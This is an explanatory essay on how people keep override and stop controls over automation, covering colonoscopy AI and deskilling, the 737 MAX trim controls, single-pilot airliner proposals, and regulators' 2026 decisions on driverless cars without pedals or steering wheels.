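A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors judge its quality partly by how often it finds adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before doctors started using it and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, so if AI use caused the drop, long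 experience did not prevent it.

Another possible explanation is that the doctors were in more of a hurry. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take other patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before it arrived, though this difference could be chance. Since AI usually helps, the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. The detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

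*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study, while two others found no loss. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues followed a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Among 4,712 matched patients, unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. Over three years, ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the same researchers wrote that the studies differ too much for definitive conclusions.

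In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with the AI and 36.3 percent afterwards, but their before and after figures were about the same once the researchers adjusted for which doctor carried out each examination. The study doesn't rule out a loss of skill among the experienced doctors, because the confidence interval still allows a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish result.

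Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, since the doctors in their own study had stopped using AI by the last measurement. Even a temporary loss matters for an override, because an operator has to take over as soon as the automation fails, without the practice a doctor gets from working several months without AI. The Polish and Japanese studies are closer to that situation, but their results conflict.

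### How disuse feeds on itself

If disuse lowers operators' chance of success, it also weakens the case for keeping the override. Suppose a plant's automation fails once every ten years, and each failure costs the firm $20 million unless an operator successfully takes over. The manual controls cost $200,000 a year. Monthly drills cost another $600,000 a year and keep the operators' chance of success at 80 percent. If we ignore mistaken interventions, the override prevents $1.6 million in expected losses a year and costs $800,000.

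A manager who assumes the operators will keep their skills cuts the drills from monthly to four a year and saves $400,000. The operators' chance of a successful override drops to 40 percent. The override now prevents $800,000 of losses a year and costs $400,000, so it is still worth the money, but the operators do badly in the drills, and the next manager sees little reason to continue them. Without any drills, the chance of success drops to 5 percent. The override then prevents $100,000 of losses a year and costs $200,000, so an accountant would correctly advise removing the controls. Yet the plant would be $800,000 a year better off with both the controls and monthly drills than with neither.

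| Drills a year | Chance of success | Losses prevented | Cost of override | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | $1.6 million | $0.8 million | +$0.8 million |
| 4 | 40% | $0.8 million | $0.4 million | +$0.4 million |
| 0 | 5% | $0.1 million | $0.2 million | −$0.1 million |

These figures are invented, and the research on pilots and doctors covers only the first link, from disuse to worse performance. But for the loop to continue, managers only have to judge the override by how well people use it now, which is a normal thing to do. A failed rescue can speed up the loop because it looks like proof that people are unreliable.

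Lost skills are harder to recover once experienced operators retire. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. Casner and colleagues similarly limit their encouraging findings about hand-flying to pilots who mastered it before they had the automation.

### What practice can do

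Organizations can break the loop by funding practice whether or not the control gets used. Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. This maintains their skill and their feel for what the plant is doing. Where that is too risky or expensive, they need a simulator. A crude simulator can teach them how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. The armed forces have long had the same problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real.

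Practice may not help operators with unfamiliar faults if it covers only familiar ones. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failed instruments no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those without learning how to diagnose a strange one. Because simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies. She also pointed out that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

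Drills also do little for attention. Planting mistakes can keep people who check office work alert, but Bainbridge thought it would be wrong to make a control system fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Displays that show what the automation is doing may help people keep track of it. According to a presentation published by NASA, such displays can reduce the problems when automation fails, but the 2014 meta-analysis tested for this effect and did not find it. Another option is automation that hands tasks back and forth between people and machines as conditions change. Johnson pooled experiments on this in *Teaming with Technology* and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

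### Stopping takes less skill than taking over

An operator who takes over has to keep the process stable by hand, often for a long time. Pressing an emergency stop takes no such skill, and a new employee can learn it in a minute. The person still has to notice the trouble and decide that it is serious enough, so poor attention and lost awareness make a stop control less effective too, but lost manual skill hardly matters. This follows from what the two tasks involve; none of these experiments compared them directly. The altimeter failure offers a hint, because all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong but 12 then strayed from their altitude, and noticing might have been enough if an airliner could safely stop in the air.

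Bainbridge's advice depends on how much a shutdown costs and how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is good enough. For somewhat faster failures, operators need responses they have rehearsed until they can do them without thinking. If a failure develops within a few seconds, no person can help, and the plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A firm that can stop its process safely may therefore be able to give up the takeover control, along with most of the training, and keep the stop control at very little expense.

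### When people make the result worse

In some systems, the operator's help makes results worse. Bainbridge described a 1980 experiment in which people did worse with a computer's assistance, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. Other experiments found that manual control was better for a single simple task, but an autopilot was better in a busy cockpit. In a 1972 study, people left the computer alone when there was little to do and overrode it much more often when they were overloaded and had the least time to think. Computers have improved much since then, so the case against casual interference is probably stronger now.

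A loss of unaided skill is not enough reason to give up the automation. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals in which AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, the average of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, and that lost skill lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Detection then improves overall as long as the AI is on for more than about 43 percent of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit because AI had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. If so, the threshold is higher.

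### Useless or neglected?

A low success rate does not show whether an override is useless or merely neglected. That depends on how well people could use it after sensible practice, and whether the result would be worth the cost of the control, the practice and any mistaken interventions. The manual controls in the example are neglected, because they are not worth their cost at a 5 percent success rate but would be at 80 percent. If the automation failed only once in a hundred years, even well-practised operators would prevent just $160,000 of losses a year at a cost of $800,000, and no amount of practice would make the override worthwhile to the firm. It could still be worthwhile to everybody else if most of the damage fell on the neighbours.

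A firm can test how much practice helps by drilling one crew regularly and not another, then giving both a fault neither has seen. If the drilled crew does much better, operators have had too little practice with the override. If both crews fail because the fault develops in seconds, more drills will not help. The test should also include some alarms where the right response is to do nothing, to see how often each crew steps in by mistake. It should come without notice, late in a quiet shift, because an operator who has just entered a simulator is alert and expecting trouble.

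## How did airliners lose crew members and backup controls, and why do two pilots remain?

Most large airliners of the 1950s and 1960s carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots at a panel of gauges and switches for the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. The engineer balanced the fuel between the tanks, divided the electrical load among the generators and worked through the checklist when a system failed. This left the pilots free to fly, and the engineer could also help if one of them fell ill. Airlines have since dropped the job almost everywhere, and the industry widely regards its removal as safe.

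### The third seat

Jet engines needed less adjustment in flight than piston engines, and designers automated much of the flight engineer's other work, including moving fuel and regulating cabin pressure. By the early 1980s, computers could also monitor the gauge readings. A screen in front of the pilots showed little in normal flight and listed any faults that occurred.

From 1948, the United States required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners above 80,000 pounds, however simple their systems were. In the mid-1960s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of workload. A manufacturer could then omit the flight engineer if it showed that two pilots could do all the work. The FAA certified the Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots.

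Airlines wanted to save a salary on every flight, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, wanted to keep a third person in the cockpit. In its own history of the dispute, ALPA says the first 737s flew with three people partly because of the union's policy, although the planes were far more automated than earlier airliners. The union had argued that a third person would help if a pilot became incapacitated, an instrument failed or the flight had to divert.

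The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 that the FAA had certified for two pilots. The union threatened a nationwide stoppage in early 1981, and President Reagan appointed a panel to settle the question. In July, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) concluded that two pilots could operate the aircraft safely and that the FAA had been right to certify it. The union accepted the result. Boeing, which had been building its first 767s with an engineer's station, converted nearly all of them to two-pilot cockpits.

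Over the next three decades, two-person crews became normal and the worldwide rate of fatal accidents per jet flight fell by well over half. Airlines also adopted better simulators, more reliable engines, and systems that warn of high ground and nearby aircraft in those years, so the fall does not prove that flight engineers had contributed nothing. But if removing them had done great harm, the rate would probably not have fallen so far.

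Individual accidents can support arguments for or against larger crews. In 1972, all three members of an Eastern Air Lines crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light while their aircraft descended into the Everglades. In 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic power, and the two pilots, the engineer and an off-duty instructor steered it to Sioux City using only the engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. A crew of two might have done worse, but such accidents are so rare that it is hard to justify carrying an engineer on every flight to prepare for them.

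Removing the flight engineer was easier to defend than most such removals. Machines had taken over the engineer's work, and the aircraft still had two pilots. Airlines had also been flying two-crew jets for about fifteen years before the panel decided, so the panel had a record to examine.

### Controls that stayed: the 737 MAX

A weakened backup control can be harder to notice than a missing crew member. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, could still see the manual controls they knew from earlier 737s, but some of those controls did less than before.

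These controls tilt the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps to hold the nose up or down. Pilots normally move it with thumb switches on the control column, which run an electric motor. If the motor runs when it shouldn't, they can disconnect it with two cutout switches, which are a stop control. They can then move the stabiliser by hand with a takeover control, two large wheels beside their knees that pull cables to the tail.

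Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act again five seconds after the pilots stopped using their thumb switches. Faulty readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

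On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser with the most natural reaction, pulling back on the column. The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash reported that Boeing bypassed this override for MCAS because the system was meant to work while the pilot was pulling.

Boeing also changed the cutout switches. On the previous generation, the 737 NG, one switch disconnected the automatic systems and the other disconnected the thumb switches, so a crew could turn off the automation and still use the motor. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both. The change may have made less difference than it seems, because the NG checklist for a runaway stabiliser already required crews to use both switches. But it removed an option that a crew might have discovered under pressure and left the hand wheel as the only way to move the stabiliser once the motor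 was off.

The manual trim wheel on the 737 MAX was smaller than on 737s of the 1980s, because Boeing had reduced it for the NG and kept that size for the MAX. A wheel with nine tenths of the diameter needs about 11 percent more force for the same turning effect. The load on the stabiliser matters more than the wheel's size, and it rises steeply with speed and when the pilots are pulling hard to keep the nose up. Old Boeing manuals described a technique in which the pilots let the nose drop to relieve the load, turned the wheel quickly, then pulled up and repeated the process. The technique requires height, and later manuals left out most of the description.

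The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report shows how these changes combined. MCAS first acted less than two minutes after take-off. The pilots pulled on their columns and partly reversed its movements with the thumb switches, then threw the cutout switches within about 40 seconds. This stopped MCAS, as Boeing had said it would. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed with the engines near take-off power. The captain asked the first officer to try the wheel, but the first officer said it was not working. More than two minutes after the crew cut off the motor, the stabiliser moved electrically again, so they must have turned it back on. They used the thumb switches only briefly, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground within half a minute.

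With hindsight, the crew could have reduced power and held the thumb switches for longer before cutting off the motor. The US and French accident investigation agencies objected that Ethiopia's 2022 final report included too little about the crew's performance. Their criticism is fair about what was physically possible, but the pilots had to work out this response near the ground, with false speed and altitude readings and a stall warning shaking the column, and they had never practised it.

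They had not practised it because Boeing had worked hard to keep it out of their training. Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new model without simulator training. The majority staff of the US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had agreed in 2011 to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training for the MAX. Southwest first ordered 150 of them, so the clause could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The staff found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a wrong MCAS command within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

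The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, more than a hundred times the value of the Southwest clause. The company bore a large share of the loss and still misjudged the risk, apparently because it assumed that pilots would almost certainly succeed, without testing ordinary crews. Certification did not correct the mistake. In its published papers on the MAX, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted that pilots could use the hand wheel to trim the aircraft throughout its range of flight. The wheel was connected, but that did not establish that a frightened crew could turn it at high speed.

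The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once for each steep-angle event, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the column. Boeing also had to separate some wiring and repair a sensor-disagreement alert that had not worked on most of the fleet. Every MAX pilot now needs simulator training, including practice with the hand wheel. Crews also have a revised checklist, with notes that flying slower reduces the load and that both pilots may have to turn the wheel together. The wheel is no bigger and the cutout switches kept their new function, so the repair relies mainly on less dangerous automation and better-prepared crews.

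### Backups without cables

Other aircraft have lost the cables altogether. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which command the actuators on the wings and tail. The Airbus A320 of 1988 kept mechanical connections to the rudder and stabiliser, so a crew could hold the aircraft roughly steady if every computer failed. The A380, which entered service in 2007, replaced these connections with a separate electrical backup. Airbus also dropped one of the usual three hydraulic systems and used electrically powered actuators instead. This second change saved roughly half a tonne, according to published accounts of the design. The saving is tiny for an aircraft that weighs more than 270 tonnes empty, but it recurs on every flight for decades.

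The manufacturer had to meet a numerical test before it could remove the old backup. Under the certification rules for large aircraft, no single failure may be catastrophic, and any combination of failures that would be catastrophic must be extremely improbable. Regulators usually take "extremely improbable" to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Suppose a control system has three channels, each of which fails once in a thousand hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, which is rare enough to pass. But if one failure in a thousand also disables the other two channels, all three will fail together about once in a million hours, a thousand times too often. Engineers therefore spend most of their effort showing that the channels are independent, for example by giving them different computers, separate wiring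 and software from different teams. A control cable provides this independence with little extra work, because a software fault cannot stop it.

Spare channels also give little protection against a wrong command that looks valid. In 2008, bad data from one unit made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 push the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than a hundred people. The pilots recovered, but they could not disconnect the computers and fly by cable. Even so, fly-by-wire aircraft have a very good safety record, partly because the same computers stop pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft by mistake.

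### One pilot awake

Manufacturers now want to reduce the cockpit crew again. Airlines carry three or four pilots on long routes, who take turns resting because the flights exceed the duty limits for two. Under proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), a long flight would carry two pilots, and one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot in the cockpit for the whole flight. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that flying without pilots could save the industry about $35 billion a year, which makes even a partial step attractive.

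EU rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA. The agency had begun work on new rules to allow extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) if they were at least as safe. It commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The researchers interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators, with one pilot away from the cockpit for up to 150 minutes. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety could not currently be demonstrated.

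Pilots already fly alone at times, which is one of the better arguments for the proposal. The other pilot may leave for the toilet, or take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the seat, followed by 20 minutes to wake up. But the proposed absence is more than three times as long as a controlled rest, and the sleeping pilot may be in another part of the aircraft.

#### Incapacitation

One danger of flying with a single pilot is that the pilot may collapse, though this is rare. US data for 1980 to 1989 include 51 cases of pilots becoming incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. The 32 cases on charter and other on-demand flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites these figures against full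 single-pilot flying. They apply less directly to eMCO, where a second pilot is on board but has to be woken.

The danger then depends on how quickly a person or monitoring system detects the incapacitation. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The NLR researchers used that average as the standard a monitoring system would have to meet, and found no available system that could detect every kind of incapacitation as well as a colleague. One suggestion was for cabin crew to check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapses at a random moment between checks, help will come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times the average detection time in the simulation. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew to make these checks.

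Partial impairment seems to be much more common than collapse. In a survey with usable answers from 4,161 pilots, respondents reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every thousand flight hours. Taken literally, that rate would mean an impaired pilot in about one of every 200 solo stretches of 150 minutes. But the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and many answers probably describe ordinary tiredness.

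#### Fatigue and sleep

A lone pilot in the cruise has little to do and nobody to talk to. In the simulator study of fatigue, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They also said they were bored, although their workload was comfortable. Laboratory studies find the same loss of attention in people who watch reliable machines, but in this case the second pilot, who is the backup, is scheduled to be asleep.

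The sleeping pilot can't take over straight away either, because people think less clearly after waking. This effect, called sleep inertia, may last up to 35 minutes. The concept allows for a recovery period, but the pilots in the experiments found it hard to keep to, especially when the captain was the one waking and something had gone wrong. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would typically have 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask before losing useful consciousness.

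Some results were more favorable to the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a solo segment, and sleep inertia had no measurable effect on their performance. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said they found it difficult to work as a team again after the interruption.

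Toilet breaks are a more ordinary obstacle. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between visits, less than the planned 150 minutes, and the pilot in the seat must keep a belt fastened.

#### Cross-checking

Two pilots continually check each other's settings and decisions. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, one lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The pilots discovered the mistake only when the other returned and they went through the decision together. This single case doesn't show how often such errors would happen. Aircraft systems can check for predictable errors, such as an altitude set too low for the terrain. But Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could check every judgement as a colleague does, and a pilot who checks their own decision may repeat the error.

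Airlines replaced the flight engineer with systems that did the engineer's tasks. The main difference from 1981 is that much of the second pilot's value lies in being another person, who may notice different things and be right when the first pilot is wrong. That also makes it hard to specify what a machine would have to do to replace the second pilot.

Full single-pilot flying would also require an aircraft that can detect almost at once if its only pilot collapses during a landing, and then land itself. Rutten and colleagues point out that such an aircraft could fly almost fully autonomously, leaving the pilot to monitor it and make sudden decisions in unforeseen situations. People perform worst in those conditions. A pilot on the ground could help, but would need a secure and reliable link. Giving each flight its own ground pilot throughout would save the airline nothing, while a ground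 pilot watching several flights would face the same boredom and sudden bursts of work as the pilot on board.

### What the manufacturers and the unions answer

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to handle long periods of cruise. Airbus told the NLR team in 2022 that it would design aircraft that manage pilot drowsiness and incapacitation, have simpler cockpits, reduce workload and cope better with failures. But the companies did not share the details, so the team could not judge whether these systems would work.

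The finding is therefore weaker than some headlines suggested. The researchers took today's cockpit as the reference, so they did not show that a well-equipped aircraft with one pilot awake would be unsafe. A manufacturer could reasonably reply that nobody intends to fly eMCO with today's cockpit, but it would then need to produce the new cockpit and evidence that it is safe.

The same study assumed that EU limits on duty time would not change. It found little financial benefit for airlines, with no expected savings to offset the cost of new systems, procedures and training. The business case may depend on persuading regulators to relax those limits as well.

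Pilots' unions say that money is the only reason for the proposal. The ECA, which represents European pilots, argues that the 737 MAX showed how commercial pressure can lead to fatal decisions in design and certification, and it warns of regulators becoming too close to manufacturers. A union white paper published by Cleared to Dream estimates that 99.9994 percent of in-flight malfunctions do not end in an accident when pilots intervene, and credits crews of at least two. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of those malfunctions one pilot could have managed alone. NASA compared crew sizes in an experiment, and Werfelman (2018) reports that its researchers found the human role critical to recovering from abnormal situations even with a single pilot, which supports keeping a pilot more clearly than it supports keeping two.

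Unions also have jobs to protect, as they did in 1981, when they were probably wrong about the engineer. That interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, but it does not weaken the argument about cross-checking.

In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the NLR findings in June, EASA said that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" and turned to what it calls the smart cockpit, with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew. Manufacturers will first have to prove the benefit of this equipment in normal flights with two pilots. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* describes the decision as abruptly halting a policy for single-pilot flying.

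In September 2026, EASA was preparing specific requirements for AI in aviation while developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, dated 6 December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation announced that it was joining the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers. The federation says it supports automation that helps two pilots but opposes any that replaces one.

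### Who has to prove it

Two separate sets of rules keep the second pilot in place. Certification rules set how many crew an aircraft needs, and operating rules set how many an airline must carry. To certify a large aircraft for one pilot, the manufacturer would have to show that one person could control the flight path, avoid collisions, navigate, communicate, manage the systems and make command decisions in every phase of flight, with all the necessary controls within reach. Even then, an airline could not fly the aircraft with one pilot until the operating rules changed. British law requires at least two pilots on public transport aircraft above 5,700 kilograms, under an article of the Air Navigation Order quoted in *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023).

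Regulators allow a single pilot in several light business jets, provided that the autopilot and other specified equipment are working, so neither rule is based on a belief that one pilot can never cope. Rutten and colleagues give the number of people at risk as one of the main reasons for treating airliners differently, since an airliner may carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a light jet.

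Whichever side has to prove its case about flying with only one pilot awake will probably lose, unless it can find evidence that accumulates faster than accidents, which are very rare. Suppose airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in 5 million flights. To be 95 percent confident that flights with one pilot awake are no worse, an airline would need about 15 million of them without a fatal accident. At 100 long-haul flights a day, that would take about 410 years. A union trying to prove harm would also struggle, because even if the change doubled the risk, the same airline would expect only one fatal accident in 68 years.

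EASA's rule puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to remove the safeguard. It also identifies evidence that manufacturers can gather without waiting for a crash, such as whether a monitoring system detects an impaired pilot within 90 seconds. Trials with two pilots will not show everything, since a pilot may behave differently when alone, but they expose equipment failures while somebody is there to correct them.

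Requiring proof can also block an improvement. If one rested pilot with excellent automation were safer than two tired ones, the rule would delay that benefit for years. Passengers would face the extra risk without knowing it, because nobody counts the accidents that a rejected design would have prevented.

For some older business jets, the burden of proof in effect shifted, and a lack of evidence of harm counted in favour of removing the second pilot. The larger models in Cessna's Citation 500 series need two pilots under their certificates, but from 1984 the FAA granted exemptions that let trained pilots fly them alone. When commenters raised safety concerns, the agency replied that no data specifically showed that single-pilot flights in the smaller Citations were less safe than two-pilot flights in the larger ones. It also expected the exemption to save operators money and produce useful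 data.

The FAA withdrew the exemptions in September 2026. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reported that, among Citations flown by one pilot, the larger ones had about twice the accident rate of the smaller ones over 18 years. This cast doubt on whether the exemptions met the requirement to provide equivalent safety or at least do no harm. The exemptions had also allowed the second pilot to be removed on condition that the remaining one was specially trained, and for some pilots that training had lapsed. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete training records, training in the wrong kind of device and falsified checks. Of the 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, 13 had lost the exemption or failed to get it extended.

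The accident figures are less conclusive than they seem. The FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, so part of the difference comes from extra flying time if the larger jets each fly more hours. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison does not measure the effect of adding a second. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in October that single-pilot flights under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot flights, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). That comparison would be much more relevant, but it is not the one in the notice. Business aviation groups have asked the agency to release its data, according to Ryan's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (2026).

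Those groups also object that the decision punishes pilots who followed the rules along with those who did not. They have proposed allowing single-pilot flight if the owner modifies the aircraft, obtains a supplemental certificate for flying it that way and completes required training. Bedford called the idea interesting. It would put the burden back on the people who want to fly alone, since the FAA would have to approve the modified aircraft before anyone could fly it without a second pilot.

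## Why are steering wheels, pedals and buttons disappearing from cars?

A carmaker saves little by leaving out the steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA estimates the saving at roughly $1,000 a vehicle, which would come to about $5 million for a fleet of 5,000. Removing the driver saves far more. If a taxi runs 16 hours a day and its driver costs $20 an hour, wages pass $1,000 in a little over three days. But an operator can save those wages without removing the controls. Waymo, the largest operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, adapts conventional cars and has left their controls in place.

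Removing the controls mainly gives designers more freedom. No seat has to face forwards, so Zoox can seat two rows of passengers opposite each other. It also prevents passengers from grabbing the wheel or kicking the brake, and leaves the maker with fewer parts to buy and fit. But the maker loses customers who sometimes want to drive. CarScoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026) suggested that Tesla should build versions of the Cybercab with and without controls, since a private owner might sometimes drive it and send it out as a taxi the rest of the time.

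### Rules written for drivers

US federal safety standards do not require a steering wheel and mention one only indirectly, as Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, pointed out in remarks reported by TTNews (2026). But the 1995 brake standard for cars and light trucks requires a pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, says this standard was written on the assumption that every vehicle would have a human driver. Other standards cover mirrors, windscreen wipers and the display that shows which gear the car is in.

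NHTSA has worked for years on rules for cars without human controls. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) discussed cars with ordinary seats but no wheel, pedals or gear selector. In January 2021, the agency signed a rule that Insurance Journal (2021) described as its first significant step toward allowing vehicles without human controls. In March 2022, it changed its crash-protection rules but kept the brake pedal requirement.

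A manufacturer whose car does not meet a standard can ask for a temporary exemption. According to Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox had to show that the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies, and NHTSA had to find the exemption in the public interest. Such an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, which is enough for a modest taxi service but too few for mass production. General Motors gave up its driverless Origin in 2024, partly because it was unsure whether regulators would accept the missing controls, according to TTNews' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

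### The summer of 2026

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal and the manual parking brake for vehicles that only software can drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as any other car. Testers would measure that distance from the moment the software sends its electronic braking command, instead of from the moment a foot presses the pedal (Crowell, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The command would have to come from a system on board, so a maker could not rely on a distant operator to work the brakes. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat.

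NHTSA also withdrew a plan for a voluntary oversight programme that day. Companies would have reported on their automated vehicles and disclosed information to the public in return for possible exemptions. The agency concluded that few companies would join. An industry group had warned that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted NHTSA to make the programme compulsory.

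Zoox received its exemption at the end of July. A year earlier, NHTSA had let the company use its existing fleet for demonstrations only (Dnistran, 2025, *Amazon's Zoox Taxi Is Clear To Operate Without A Steering Wheel*). The new exemption covers parts of eight standards and allows up to 5,000 vehicles over the two years to 31 July 2028. Zoox may charge fares where states and cities agree, but it may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must employ its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where it runs, and report crashes and inappropriate stops (Reuters report in Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA can widen or narrow what the cars may do based on how they perform, and it can withdraw the exemption.

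### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla put the Cybercab on the road without asking for an exemption, which would have limited it to 2,500 cars a year. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks them afterwards, so Tesla declared that the Cybercab met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry at the launch that covers an estimated 1,000 cars, according to its one-page case summary, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

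A week later, the agency issued a legal order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reported that incomplete or untruthful answers could bring penalties of up to $139 million. NHTSA asked how a car without pedals meets a standard that calls for a foot control, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla did and then removed them, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

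Lambert expects Tesla to argue that standards written for human drivers do not apply to driverless cars, but NHTSA's actions suggest that they do. The agency required Zoox to obtain an exemption from the same brake standard, and it would have little need to amend the standard if it did not already cover driverless cars. When it announced the inquiry, NHTSA also said that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes revising them. But the agency agrees with Tesla about what the rule should be. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the two share a goal but may disagree about how quickly to reach it, so NHTSA seems unlikely to order Tesla to install pedals.

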